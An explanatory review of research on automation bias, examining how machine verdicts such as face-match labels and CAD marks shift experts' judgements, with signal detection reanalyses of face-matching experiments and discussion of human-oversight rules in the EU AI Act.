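# How AI recommendation labels affect experts' own assessment of the evidence

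## What changes when an expert sees a machine's verdict beside the evidence

Radiologists, pathologists, border officers and other experts now often work with software that displays its own verdict next to the material they have to assess. Researchers began studying the effect of such verdicts in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s and later studied it in medicine, public administration and face matching. They have usually found that people tend to get more cases right with a good system than without one, but tend to do worse than they would have alone on the cases where the system errs.

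An officer at a passport desk might see two photographs, one from the passport and one from the desk's camera, beside a green sign that reads "same". If the officer looks, agrees and lets the traveller through, both the machine and the officer have nominally compared the faces. Whether the officer's comparison adds anything depends on what the officer would have concluded without the sign.

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 travellers get a green sign and 20 of them carry someone else's passport. An officer who would spot 80 per cent of those impostors unaided stops 16 of them. If seeing the sign makes her spot only half, 10 get through instead of 4. If she always goes along with the sign, all 20 get through. If the machine misses a share *m* of impostors and the officer misses a share *h* of those who reach her with a green sign, together they miss *m* × *h*. Showing her the sign doesn't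 change *m*, but it can raise *h*. When *h* = 1, the combined miss rate is *m*, the same as with no officer.

A supervisor would have trouble telling the officer's best work from her worst, because she agrees with the sign 99.84 per cent of the time at her best and 100 per cent at her worst, leaving aside honest travellers she stops by mistake.

### Labels, evidence and two kinds of error

A label is any machine verdict shown with a case, whether a word, a category, a score, a coloured sign or a marked region on a scan. The evidence is the primary material, such as a pair of faces, a mammogram or a patient record. An independent assessment is a judgement someone forms from the evidence without knowing the label.

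Human and machine errors can still be related even when the officer's judgement is independent in this sense. Two people who look very alike may fool the software and the officer for the same reason, so an officer who has never seen the sign may still do worse on the impostors the machine misses than on impostors in general. The 80 per cent in the example must therefore be her rate on the hard cases that the machine lets through.

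A misleading label is one that is wrong about the case, including a missing mark where there should be one. Prominence is how much a label stands out because of its colour, size, position or timing, regardless of its content. This distinction is harder to apply to green, which both catches the eye and means "go".

A label can be right or wrong, and the expert can follow it or overrule it, which gives four outcomes. Following a right label and overruling a wrong one are successes. Most writers on the subject worry chiefly about experts following a wrong label, but overruling a right one is also an error, and it is easy to forget. An officer who distrusted every green sign would never follow a wrong one, but she would delay many honest travellers.

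*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on a series of experiments, divides the errors people make with a misleading aid into omission and commission errors. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the aid didn't detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's directive or warning without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. A radiologist makes a commission error if she recalls a patient for tests because the software circled harmless tissue on a mammogram. This lowers her specificity, the share of negative cases she clears. She makes an omission error if she passes over a cancer because the software left it unmarked, which lowers her sensitivity, the share of true cases she detects.

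An explicit "same" or "normal" fits this scheme less neatly, because it is both a verdict and a signal that no action is needed. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), cites a 2006 study by Dixon that distinguishes "reliance", which is going along with a signal that all is well, from "compliance", which is going along with a signal that calls for action. In these terms, the officer who lets an impostor through when the sign is green is showing reliance.

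### From cockpits to clinics

Automation bias means acting on a machine's output, or on the absence of output, despite contrary evidence available to the user. The term comes from aviation research. Airlines and safety agencies had introduced flight computers largely to reduce human error, and the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka asked whether the computers also created new kinds of error. The phrase was in use by 1996, when it appeared in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996). Reporting an experiment with pilots of aircraft that have electronic instrument displays, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described the bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). That wording implies that people err because they stop searching, while the definition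 above leaves the cause open.

Skitka tested the idea on 80 lay participants, all undergraduates. In a simplified flight simulator, they used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a directive that the instruments contradicted six times. The students knew that the aid was fallible and the instruments were not.

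Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was 94, so overrating the machine does not explain these errors. Yet the aided group did better over the whole session, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, so total performance alone would have favoured keeping the aid.

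The balance between omission and commission errors varies considerably between tasks. Goddard found aviation studies in which commission errors outnumbered omission errors, but also one by Mosier and colleagues in which participants made 55 per cent of the possible omission errors and no commission errors.

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed the research with a focus on healthcare. It found that decision support improved performance overall in most studies, but that researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it introduced. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent (risk ratio 1.26, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

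In Goddard's thesis, clinicians who saw erroneous advice made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 decisions (54 per cent), while clinicians who judged comparable cases without the advice made the same error in 172 of 407 (42 per cent). The cases were hard, and if the two groups were comparable, nearly four in five of the errors under wrong advice would have happened anyway. A clinician who agrees with a wrong label was therefore not necessarily swayed by it.

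The evidence base is also narrow. Goddard pooled four studies from 1995 to 2009 and called the result "indicative". In three, doctors read electrocardiograms with a computer's written interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated and handwritten drug orders, which is quite different from judging a case with a verdict beside it.

Goddard preferred another measure, the "negative consultation", in which a clinician has the right answer before consulting the system and a wrong one afterwards. This excludes clinicians who would have been wrong anyway. Across four studies, negative consultations made up 6 to 11 per cent of cases. In Friedman's 1999 study, which had the lowest rate, clinicians changed wrong answers to right ones in 12 per cent of cases, twice as often as they changed right answers to wrong ones. In McKibbon's 2006 study, which had the highest rate,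 clinicians consulted electronic reference sources of their own choosing, so the 11 per cent reflects the effect of looking things up more than the effect of a label.

A recent experiment with specialists produced a result in the same range. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate displayed. The experts' estimates improved overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases inaccurate AI advice overturned a correct assessment. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since people sometimes give different estimates for the same image even without AI advice. The older before-and-after studies have the same weakness, and Goddard excluded them from the pooled analysis because they had no control group.

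### Human review as a safeguard

These numbers matter partly because many institutions rely on a human check. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, point out that many automated government systems are only partly automated, with an official "in the loop", and they name automation bias as a risk to the quality of decisions. In medicine, Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, lists mandatory human oversight among the most commonly proposed safeguards for diagnostic AI. The case for such oversight assumes that the machine's verdict has not already determined the person's judgement.

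In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of research, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat automation bias as a risk to human autonomy. They define it as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, which can lead people to overlook problems or follow bad advice. Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. These results are more relevant to routine labelling than to specialists reading a patient's scan, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues caution that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability.

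Proposed remedies for over-reliance on AI include helping users form accurate expectations of a system, making them think slowly before they accept a suggestion, and running "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff rely on the AI too much. The usefulness of these measures depends heavily on context. People often delegate to a machine because it is convenient, so a remedy that takes away the convenience also takes away their reason for using it.

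Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it (which the article calls "automation bias"), and disregard or override the output when they see fit. For remote biometric identification, which picks a person out of many at a distance, two competent people must also separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law finds that disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum. The article does not require those two people to judge the faces before they learn that the machine has found a match. The officer's one-to-one passport comparison falls outside the high-risk biometric category, which exempts systems whose only purpose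 is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". It is unclear whether awareness of the bias does much to reduce it. In one trial cited by Sánchez, erroneous advice from a model still misled physicians who had received training in AI literacy.

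### Four explanations and what each predicts

A sensible remedy depends on why the label changes the expert's judgement. If the label draws the expert's eyes away from the evidence, a designer might make it smaller. But that would do little for an expert who has studied the evidence closely and then deferred to the label. There are four competing views of why the judgement changes.

- On the attention view, the label or the region it marks captures attention that would otherwise go to the rest of the evidence. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) gives an account of this family, an "attentional integration" of the research on complacency and on automation bias.
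- On the decision view, the expert examines the evidence as before but needs less of it to agree with the label than to contradict it.
- On the effort view, a ready-made answer makes further checking seem less worth the trouble, so the expert stops sooner.
- On the information view, the label is one more piece of evidence, usually a good one, and experts who give it weight accept some errors on misleading labels in return for more correct answers overall.

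Each view leads to different expectations about where experts look, how long they take and which mistakes they make. Researchers can test the expectations about where experts look with an eye tracker, which records fixations, the pauses of the eye on one spot.

| View | Looking | Time spent | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Fewer fixations on evidence away from the label and its marks | Less on the evidence, though the total may hold steady | Misses of features that the expert never took in; more of them with a more prominent label |
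| Decision | Much the same as without a label | Much the same, or longer when label and evidence conflict | Wrong answers in the label's direction even after a close look at the deciding feature |
| Effort | A search that ends early | Shorter, above all where checking is laborious | More under heavy workload; fewer when experts must account for their decisions |
| Information | Less where the label has a good record, more where it has a poor one | Rises and falls with the label's record in the same way | More on misleading labels, outnumbered by the errors that right labels prevent |

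The attention and effort explanations both predict that experts will look less at the evidence. Changing one thing at a time can separate them. Making the label less conspicuous should help if it is drawing attention away from the evidence, while making the evidence easier to check should help if experts are avoiding the effort. Eye movements alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because they show where a person looked but not what they took in.

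## The view that labels draw attention away from the evidence

People see fine detail only where they are looking, and they can closely examine only a little of what they see. Judging whether two photographs show the same stranger, or whether a mammogram contains a tumour, takes a lot of attention because the answer may depend on the shape of an ear or a faint patch of tissue. According to the attention view, the label takes up some of that attention, so an expert may miss the details she would need to correct the machine.

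A label could draw an expert's attention away from the evidence in several ways. A conspicuous label might capture her attention whether she wants it to or not. She might also look at it deliberately, because it has usually been right and is quicker to read than evidence such as a face. If the label marks a region of an image, she might examine that region and not search the rest.

These mechanisms need different remedies. A smaller or duller label should capture less attention, but it wouldn't deter someone who looks at it on purpose. Experts may stop looking early because the label captures their attention involuntarily or because they choose to as a strategy. This is mainly a danger in searches, where the target may be anywhere in a large image, and less so in passport checks, where the officer has only two faces to look at.

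Involuntary capture of attention also seems too brief to reduce accuracy much by itself. The officer can read the word "same" in a fraction of a second and then look back at the faces. Capture would cause many errors only if it changed what she did next, for example by making her finish sooner.

### Looking without taking in

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey developed the attention view into a general model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They describe complacency as checking an automated system too little because it seems to be working. It arises when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, as they did for the students in Skitka's experiment. Researchers had usually treated automation bias separately, as a bias in decision-making, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that it also depends on attention.

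In their model, how much attention people give to checking depends on the person, the situation and the machine. If the machine is reliable, skipping a check rarely has bad consequences, so people gradually check less. An obvious failure can reverse this, but such failures are rare with a reliable machine.

A label can draw someone's attention away from the evidence even while they are looking at it. A person can look straight at a gauge that contradicts the machine and fail to process the reading, much as a driver can look towards a motorcycle and still pull out in front of it. This would explain how a pilot can check the right instrument and then follow a wrong directive. It also makes the model harder to refute, because the model fits both people who look away from the evidence and people who look at it. A fair test needs some other sign that the person took in the evidence, such as being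 able to report afterwards what the gauge showed.

### Pointing at one target and missing another

Some of the most striking results for the attention view come from research on military displays. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested eight army personnel and eight civilians in a room whose walls showed hilly terrain. They wore glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display, which lays symbols over the wearer's view of the world. They had to find a tank, a soldier or a land mine hidden in the terrain while monitoring a bar on the display. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, but never towards a soldier, and turned into an aiming mark once the target came into view.

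One trial in ten also contained a nuclear device, close to either a tank or a soldier. No arrow pointed to the device, but it stood out from the background more than the other targets did, and participants knew that reporting it took precedence. They reported it in 72 per cent of cases when it was near a soldier and in 53 per cent when it was near a tank marked by an arrow. They found almost all of the expected targets, and the arrow greatly shortened their search for mines. But it apparently also made them more likely to miss a more important target nearby, an effect Yeh and colleagues call cognitive tunnelling.

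Participants may have missed the device because they had already ended the trial, rather than because the arrow narrowed their attention. They could report only one object in each trial, so anyone who reported the tank lost the chance to report the device. The arrow helped them find tanks quickly, and this alone would have left less time to come across the device. When participants did report the device, they responded faster if it was near a tank than if it was near a soldier, as one would expect if they reported it only when they saw it early. Another weakness of the design is that tanks always had an arrow and soldiers never did, so differences in how the two targets looked could also have affected the results.

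### Marks that cut a search short

Radiologists have long used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a scan. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe imitated it in a 2012 eye-tracking study, *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* A red circle sometimes surrounded the target and sometimes something else. In the second case, participants were more likely to miss a target elsewhere in the display. They also looked at less of the display when marks were present, which is direct evidence for the attention view.

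People who stop searching early usually answer sooner, but the participants did not. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, point out that the study was not designed to test for early stopping and that some images had several marks, which makes the timing hard to interpret. They ran their own experiment with 163 lay participants, most recruited online. Each image contained 12 rotated letters, partly obscured by visual noise that resembled breast tissue. Participants had to say whether one letter was a T or all were Ls. A third of the images contained a T.

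One group saw no circles. The other two saw a red circle around one letter in every image that contained a T and in half of the images that didn't. When there was a T, the circle surrounded it in 75 per cent of images for one of these two groups and 25 per cent for the other.

| | No circles | Circle usually wrong (25 per cent) | Circle usually right (75 per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ts found, all images | 63% | 67% | 78% |
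| Ts found when the circle was on the T | – | 84% | 89% |
| Ts found when the circle was on an L | – | 62% | 42% |
| Time to answer "no T" correctly, circle present | – | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |
| Time to answer "no T" correctly, no circle | 4.4 s | 4.4 s | 3.5 s |

The group with the better circles found the most Ts overall. But when the circle was on an L, they found only 42 per cent of the Ts, compared with 63 per cent for the group without circles. They also gave up sooner when there was nothing to find. Much of this was because they searched faster in general, even on images without a circle. A circle made them a further quarter of a second faster.

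The group with unreliable circles did about as well on the wrongly marked images as people who saw no circles. The circle looked the same in both groups, so it should have harmed both equally if it did harm simply by catching the eye. Participants seem to have adjusted their search to the circle's reliability, which made some sense. For the group with reliable circles, a circle on an L appeared with a T elsewhere in a twelfth of all images and with no T in a third, so once they had ruled out the circled letter, there was a 20 per cent chance that a T remained to be found. For the group with unreliable circles, the chance was 43 per cent. Participants had some grasp of this difference. When asked to estimate these chances, the two groups gave averages of 23 and 37 per cent.

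Involuntary capture can also shorten a search. In an earlier experiment by Moher, a conspicuous object was never the target, so participants had no reason to look at it. When it was present, they still missed more targets, and they gave up sooner on searches that had no target. Capture can do lasting harm only if it changes later behaviour, as it did here. Moher and colleagues suggest that the bright red bars in that experiment may have been more prominent than the thin circle in the later one, and that capture and strategy may both contribute.

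Not every study has found faster answers. Russell and Kunar found that participants took longer when a mark was on a non-target than when there was no mark. Most of their data came from sessions in which only 2 per cent of the images contained a target, and Moher and colleagues think the odds participants learned in those sessions may explain the difference.

People miss rare targets disproportionately often, which matters in medicine because most screening mammograms contain no cancer. *The message matters* cites an estimate that 20 to 40 per cent of breast cancers go undetected at the initial screening. Melina Kunar's laboratory has tried to reproduce these conditions with real mammograms. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, for example, the researchers gave medically untrained participants 200 mammograms and edited a cancer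 into 12 of them. They made sure that each cancer was easy to recognise when viewed directly. This is a good way to study attention, because a person who misses such a cancer has probably not looked at it properly.

If marks divert people from the rest of the image, they should do less harm when they appear after the search. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compares marks shown with the mammogram to marks shown only after participants had searched and given an answer, which they could then change. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. When the mark was correct, however, they missed 11 per cent of the cancers, while participants who saw the marks from the start missed 6 per cent. The attention view would predict these results, although people may also be less willing to change an answer they have already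 given.

In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson found that participants told to disregard the marks made fewer errors in response to wrong marks, but still relied on the marks too much. Parasuraman and Manzey had concluded that instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Kunar and Watson's result suggests that instructions can reduce it, and that part of the effect is outside people's control.

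### Coloured labels beside faces

Face matching is a harder case for the attention view, because a pair of faces leaves little to search and a label in the corner of the screen doesn't single out any part of them. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports three experiments modelled on airport e-gates, where software compares travellers with their passport photographs and a human operator supervises. Each experiment had 30 participants, all undergraduates.

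The students judged 210 pairs of photographs, of which 195 showed the same person and 15 showed two people who looked alike. One photograph in each pair was a standardised portrait and the other came from a student identity card. A label in the bottom right corner was marked "same" in green, "different" in red or "unresolved" in yellow. The labels were right for 60 per cent of the pairs, wrong for 20 per cent and "unresolved" for 20 per cent. Across participants, each pair appeared with each kind of label equally often, so differences between the faces can't explain the results.

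In the first experiment, the researchers told the students to ignore the labels. In the second, they said that most labels were right but some were wrong, and told the students to check each pair carefully.

| Percentage of correct answers | Right label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (ignore labels), same person | 81 | 76 | 72 |
| Experiment 1 (ignore labels), different people | 69 | 63 | 61 |
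| Experiment 2 (check labels), same person | 85 | 74 | 66 |
| Experiment 2 (check labels), different people | 70 | 69 | 48 |

Even students who were trying to ignore the labels did worse with wrong labels than with right ones. The differences from "unresolved" were too small to be statistically reliable, so this experiment can't show how much of the gap arose because wrong labels hurt and how much because right ones helped. The second experiment gives clearer evidence. When the photographs showed different people, a correct "different" was hardly any better than "unresolved", but an incorrect "same" led to more errors of the kind that let impostors through at a border, reducing accuracy by 21 points.

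The third experiment encouraged students to trust the labels by including no wrong ones in the first two blocks of 70 pairs, and by telling students after each answer in the first block whether they were correct. The last block did include wrong labels. Accuracy there was 25 points lower with wrong labels than with right ones for pairs showing the same person, and 39 points lower for pairs showing different people. The 39-point figure is uncertain because each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people in that block. Across both kinds of pair, students did reliably worse on wrong labels than those in the first experiment, but not reliably worse than those in the second.

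A supporter of the attention view can explain all of this. On this view, the students in the first experiment couldn't help noticing a coloured label about half the size of the smaller photograph, and later groups looked at the labels more and the faces less as they had more reason to use the labels. Fysh and Bindemann suggest such strategic attention as a possible explanation for the last block, but they did not record eye movements. They also cite research showing that faces attract and hold attention better than other objects, which makes it less likely that a coloured box captured attention involuntarily. The same research found that people can turn their attention to other objects when this helps with the task.

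The faces must have influenced at least some of the students' answers. In the second experiment, the students got 15 per cent of the correctly labelled same-person pairs wrong, and 30 per cent of the correctly labelled pairs of different people. They could have avoided these errors by following the labels.

Real operators may be more vulnerable than the students. They typically supervise up to seven e-gates at once, and Parasuraman and Manzey associate this kind of multitasking with complacency. They also have more reason to trust the machine. European border authorities expect e-gates to accept only about 0.1 per cent of impostors, whereas a fifth of the labels in the first two experiments were wrong.

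### The same errors without any loss of attention

A shift in the threshold for saying "same" could also produce these accuracy figures, so they do not by themselves show that labels draw attention away from the faces. Suppose an officer studies two faces carefully and leans slightly towards thinking that they show different people. With no label, she would stop the traveller. With a green "same" label, she might want stronger grounds before contradicting the machine, and so let him through, even though she had looked at the faces just as long and seen just as much. A red "different" could push her the other way and make her stop an honest traveller. Right labels would therefore raise her accuracy and wrong ones would lower it, and the effect would grow with her trust in the machine, as it did across Fysh and Bindemann's experiments.

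One of their results fits a changed threshold better than lost attention. In the third experiment, students were correct on 88 per cent of the "unresolved" pairs that showed the same person, up from about 75 per cent in the first two experiments. On pairs that showed different people, they were correct on only 40 per cent, down from between 63 and 69 per cent. If the students had paid less attention to the faces, they should have done worse on both kinds of pair. Instead they became more inclined to say "same", even when the label gave them no answer. They had probably come to expect a match, because they had just completed a block with feedback in which 65 of the 70 pairs showed the same person. Each student saw very few of the unresolved pairs that showed different people, so the 40 per cent is less certain than the rise on same-person pairs, which is based on many more.

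Even marks that steer a search seem to affect the decision as well. In one of Kunar and Watson's experiments, participants were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the mark was wrong. They had found the mass, so the error was in how they judged it. Kunar's laboratory has seen this effect in some but not all of its experiments, and Kunar and Watson leave it to future work to establish when marks affect judgement as well as search.

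## The view that labels shift the decision, not the looking

The decision view and the attention view both predict more errors when the label is wrong, so counting errors can't show which is right. Researchers can distinguish them using signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 book. It measures how much a judge sees separately from how much evidence she needs before saying "same" or "malignant".

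### Separating what people see from what they decide

The theory assumes that every case leaves the judge with an impression of a certain strength. In face matching, that strength is how alike the two photographs look to her. Photographs of the same person usually look more alike than photographs of two different people, but some strangers resemble each other and a person's appearance changes over time. The judge therefore needs a threshold, and she says "same" when the resemblance exceeds it.

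Discriminability (d′, pronounced "d prime") is the distance between her average impressions of the two kinds of pair, measured in units of the spread of those impressions. The criterion (c) is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. If c is zero, she leans neither way. A positive c means she wants a stronger resemblance before she says "same", and a negative c means she accepts a weaker one. Many papers call d′ "sensitivity", but it differs from sensitivity in the medical sense.

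Researchers estimate both quantities from two percentages. The hit rate is the share of same-person pairs that the judge calls "same". The false-alarm rate is the share of different-person pairs that she also calls "same", so at a border a false alarm is an impostor who gets through. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

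c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes roughly 1 and 16 per cent becomes roughly −1. The formulas require the judge's impressions to vary equally widely for both kinds of pair.

Suppose an officer working without a sign accepts 84 per cent of honest travellers and 16 per cent of impostors. A green "same" sign could lead her to accept nearly twice as many impostors in either of two ways.

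| Hypothetical officer | Honest travellers accepted | Impostors accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Sign lowers her threshold | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| Sign takes her attention from the faces | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

Either change would make the officer miss more impostors, but the two affect honest travellers differently. She stops fewer of them than before if she has lowered her threshold for letting people through, and more if she is seeing less. Lost attention should therefore lower d′, while a bias towards the label should move c.

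### An experiment with uninformative labels

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, used these measures to test the attention explanation that Fysh and Bindemann had suggested for their own results. They recruited 376 lay volunteers in Maryland, who were also taking part in a larger trial of biometric equipment, and excluded 33 who made mistakes on easy pairs of celebrity faces. The volunteers judged 12 other pairs on paper, half of them showing the same person. The researchers had used a commercial face-matching algorithm to help them pick difficult pairs. The volunteers had no time limit and answered on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain these are different people" to "absolutely certain this is the same person".

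One group saw no labels. The others saw each pair on either a green page labelled "same person" or an orange page labelled "different people", and read that the label came from a computer or from a human. Each pair was labelled "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the other half, so the labels were right only half the time and gave no information about the faces.

Howard and colleagues calculated the rates by counting "somewhat certain this is the same person" and anything stronger as "same", and all other answers, including "not sure", as "different".

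| Label | Hits | False alarms | Correct | d′ (95 per cent interval) | c (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 75% | 1.39 (1.24 to 1.55) | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.26) |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 73% | 1.24 (1.09 to 1.38) | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 75% | 1.38 (1.23 to 1.53) | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.36) |

In the "same" row, for example, z(0.72) is 0.58 and z(0.25) is −0.67. So d′ is about 1.25 (1.24 from the unrounded percentages), and c is −½ × (0.58 − 0.67), or about 0.05.

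Volunteers who saw "same" accepted more of both the true and the false matches, as they would with a lower threshold. The intervals for c under the two labels don't overlap, and the value without a label lies midway between them, but the intervals for d′ overlap. Howard and colleagues concluded that the labels had biased the volunteers' decisions without drawing their attention away from the faces.

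The supposed source of the verdict made almost no difference. Seeing "same" instead of "different" raised false alarms by 8.7 percentage points when the source was a computer and by 8.3 points when it was a human. Yet 18 per cent of volunteers in the human group said they did not trust other people to identify someone, while only 8 per cent of the computer group said this of computers. People may be inclined to go along with any earlier verdict, in which case "automation bias" is too narrow a name for this effect.

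On average, the same pair scored 0.39 points higher when labelled "same" than when labelled "different", and the difference was statistically reliable for six of the 12 pairs. That is less than half a step, so the abstract overstates the usual effect when it describes a shift "by a full step along the response scale". The full step applies only in the middle of the scale, where a label could move an answer from "not sure" to "somewhat certain". A shift matters most there because it can change what the officer does.

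### Whether the volunteers really saw as much

Although the intervals overlap, d′ may have fallen. It was 0.15 lower with a "same" label than with none, and a rough calculation from the published intervals puts the true difference between a gain of 0.06 and a loss of 0.36. If the estimates in the table are exactly right, the lower threshold alone would have raised false alarms from about 20 to 23 per cent, and the lower d′ would have added another two percentage points. The lower d′ would then account for about two-fifths of the increase.

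The full range of ratings gives better evidence that a large loss of discriminability is unlikely. Howard and colleagues used these ratings to calculate the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. This chance differed by less than 0.02 between conditions, which corresponds to a difference in d′ of roughly 0.1.

But the volunteers had only 12 pairs to judge, as much time as they wanted and nothing else to do. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right about multitasking, an officer supervising seven gates might well lose discriminability even though these volunteers did not.

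Occasional copying would also produce nearly the same numbers. Suppose the volunteers adopted the label about 7 per cent of the time, without comparing the faces, and otherwise judged as the unlabelled group did. They would have made 72 per cent hits and 25 per cent false alarms with "same" labels, exactly the published figures. With "different" labels, the rates would have been 65 and 18 per cent, each within about a point of the published figure. We therefore can't tell from the averages whether everyone leaned slightly towards the label or a few answers were copied from it without comparing the faces. A record of how long volunteers spent on each pair, or of where they looked, would help to settle this.

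The theory also can't distinguish a change in how the faces look from a change in how the volunteer decides. The hit and false-alarm rates would change in exactly the same way whether a green "same" made every pair of faces look a little more alike or only lowered her threshold. Howard and colleagues describe their result in both ways. Early in the paper they write that the label "shifts the human's perception of face similarity", but in their conclusion they place the effect at "higher levels of decision making". The difference could matter for training, because an officer who knows that she is demanding too little evidence can try to demand more, but the bias is harder to correct if the faces look more alike to her.

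### The passport experiments in the same terms

Fysh and Bindemann's experiments allow a second test, since their students saw "same", "different" and "unresolved" labels on both matching and mismatched pairs. Fysh and Bindemann analysed d′ and the criterion in a supplement, but in the paper itself they compare correct labels with incorrect ones. That comparison suits the question of how much harm a misleading label does, but it can't separate discriminability from bias.

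If the "same" and "different" labels move the students' threshold in opposite directions, calculating d′ separately for right and wrong labels treats that shift as a difference in discriminability. This happens because, when the labels are right, hits come from pairs marked "same" and false alarms from pairs marked "different". In the second experiment, the calculation gives a d′ of 1.56 for right labels and 0.36 for wrong ones, which makes the students look much worse at comparing faces when the label is wrong.

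The calculation should instead keep the label's wording constant. The hit rate for "same" comes from same-person pairs correctly labelled "same", and the false-alarm rate comes from different-person pairs wrongly labelled "same". The following figures are recalculated this way from the average accuracies in the paper, and Fysh and Bindemann did not report them.

| Experiment | Label | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
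|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignore labels) | "Same" | 81% | 39% | 1.16 | −0.30 |
| 1 (ignore labels) | "Different" | 72% | 31% | 1.08 | −0.04 |
| 1 (ignore labels) | "Unresolved" | 76% | 37% | 1.04 | −0.19 |
| 2 (check labels) | "Same" | 85% | 52% | 0.99 | −0.54 |
| 2 (check labels) | "Different" | 66% | 30% | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 2 (check labels) | "Unresolved" | 74% | 31% | 1.14 | −0.07 |

The apparent collapse disappears, since d′ in the first experiment was about the same for all three labels and, if anything, slightly higher when the label gave an answer. The threshold moved by 0.26 between the "same" and "different" labels, close to the 0.22 in Howard and colleagues' experiment. In the second experiment, when the students knew most labels were right and did not try to ignore them, the threshold moved by 0.60. The instructions mainly changed how much the students favoured the label's answer.

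In the second experiment, d′ does dip slightly, from 1.14 with "unresolved" to 0.99 and 0.94 with a definite answer. This could reflect some lost attention, but there are too few data to tell. Each student saw only three wrongly labelled pairs of different people and three unresolved ones, giving 90 judgements of each kind across the group. Even if all 90 were independent, the margin of error on the difference in d′ between "same" and "unresolved" would be about ±0.4.

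Averaging across people can also lower d′ artificially. If two officers each have a d′ of 2, but one has a c of −1 and the other a c of +1, their averaged hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of only 1.28. If some students followed the labels closely and others ignored them, the group's d′ would have dropped for the same reason, without anyone getting worse at telling faces apart. Howard and colleagues also had to use group averages, because many of their volunteers got all or none of their few pairs right, and the formulas don't work at 0 or 100 per cent.

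"Unresolved" isn't a perfect baseline either, because it is also a label. A student who sees it learns that the machine has failed and that the decision is hers. She might look at those faces harder than she would with no label, which would make the definite labels seem to reduce d′.

For the unresolved pairs in the third experiment, where the students had probably come to expect a match, the same recalculation gives a d′ of 0.92 and a c of −0.71. This threshold is far lower than in the first two experiments, where c was −0.19 and −0.07.

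Expectations of this kind move the threshold in other studies too. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three face-matching experiments that used the predictions of a real algorithm, which was right about 93 per cent of the time. Changing the proportion of mismatched pairs biased participants' answers but did not change how well they did overall. In all three experiments, participants often failed to reject wrong predictions. Some of the pairs the algorithm got wrong may also have been hard for people, so the label may not explain all of the lower accuracy on those pairs.

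A less categorical label might be easier to resist. In a 2024 study by Mueller and colleagues, which Kokje and colleagues summarise, participants did equally well with a similarity score and with a plain verdict, but the plain verdict biased their answers more. When Kokje and colleagues added a score to the verdict, overall performance improved marginally and participants felt more certain of their decisions, but they were no better at rejecting wrong predictions.

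### When the label is a number

Many experts give an estimate instead of choosing between two answers, so they have no single threshold to move. A displayed number can still pull their estimate towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring, after a 1974 paper in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even an irrelevant number can influence a later judgement.

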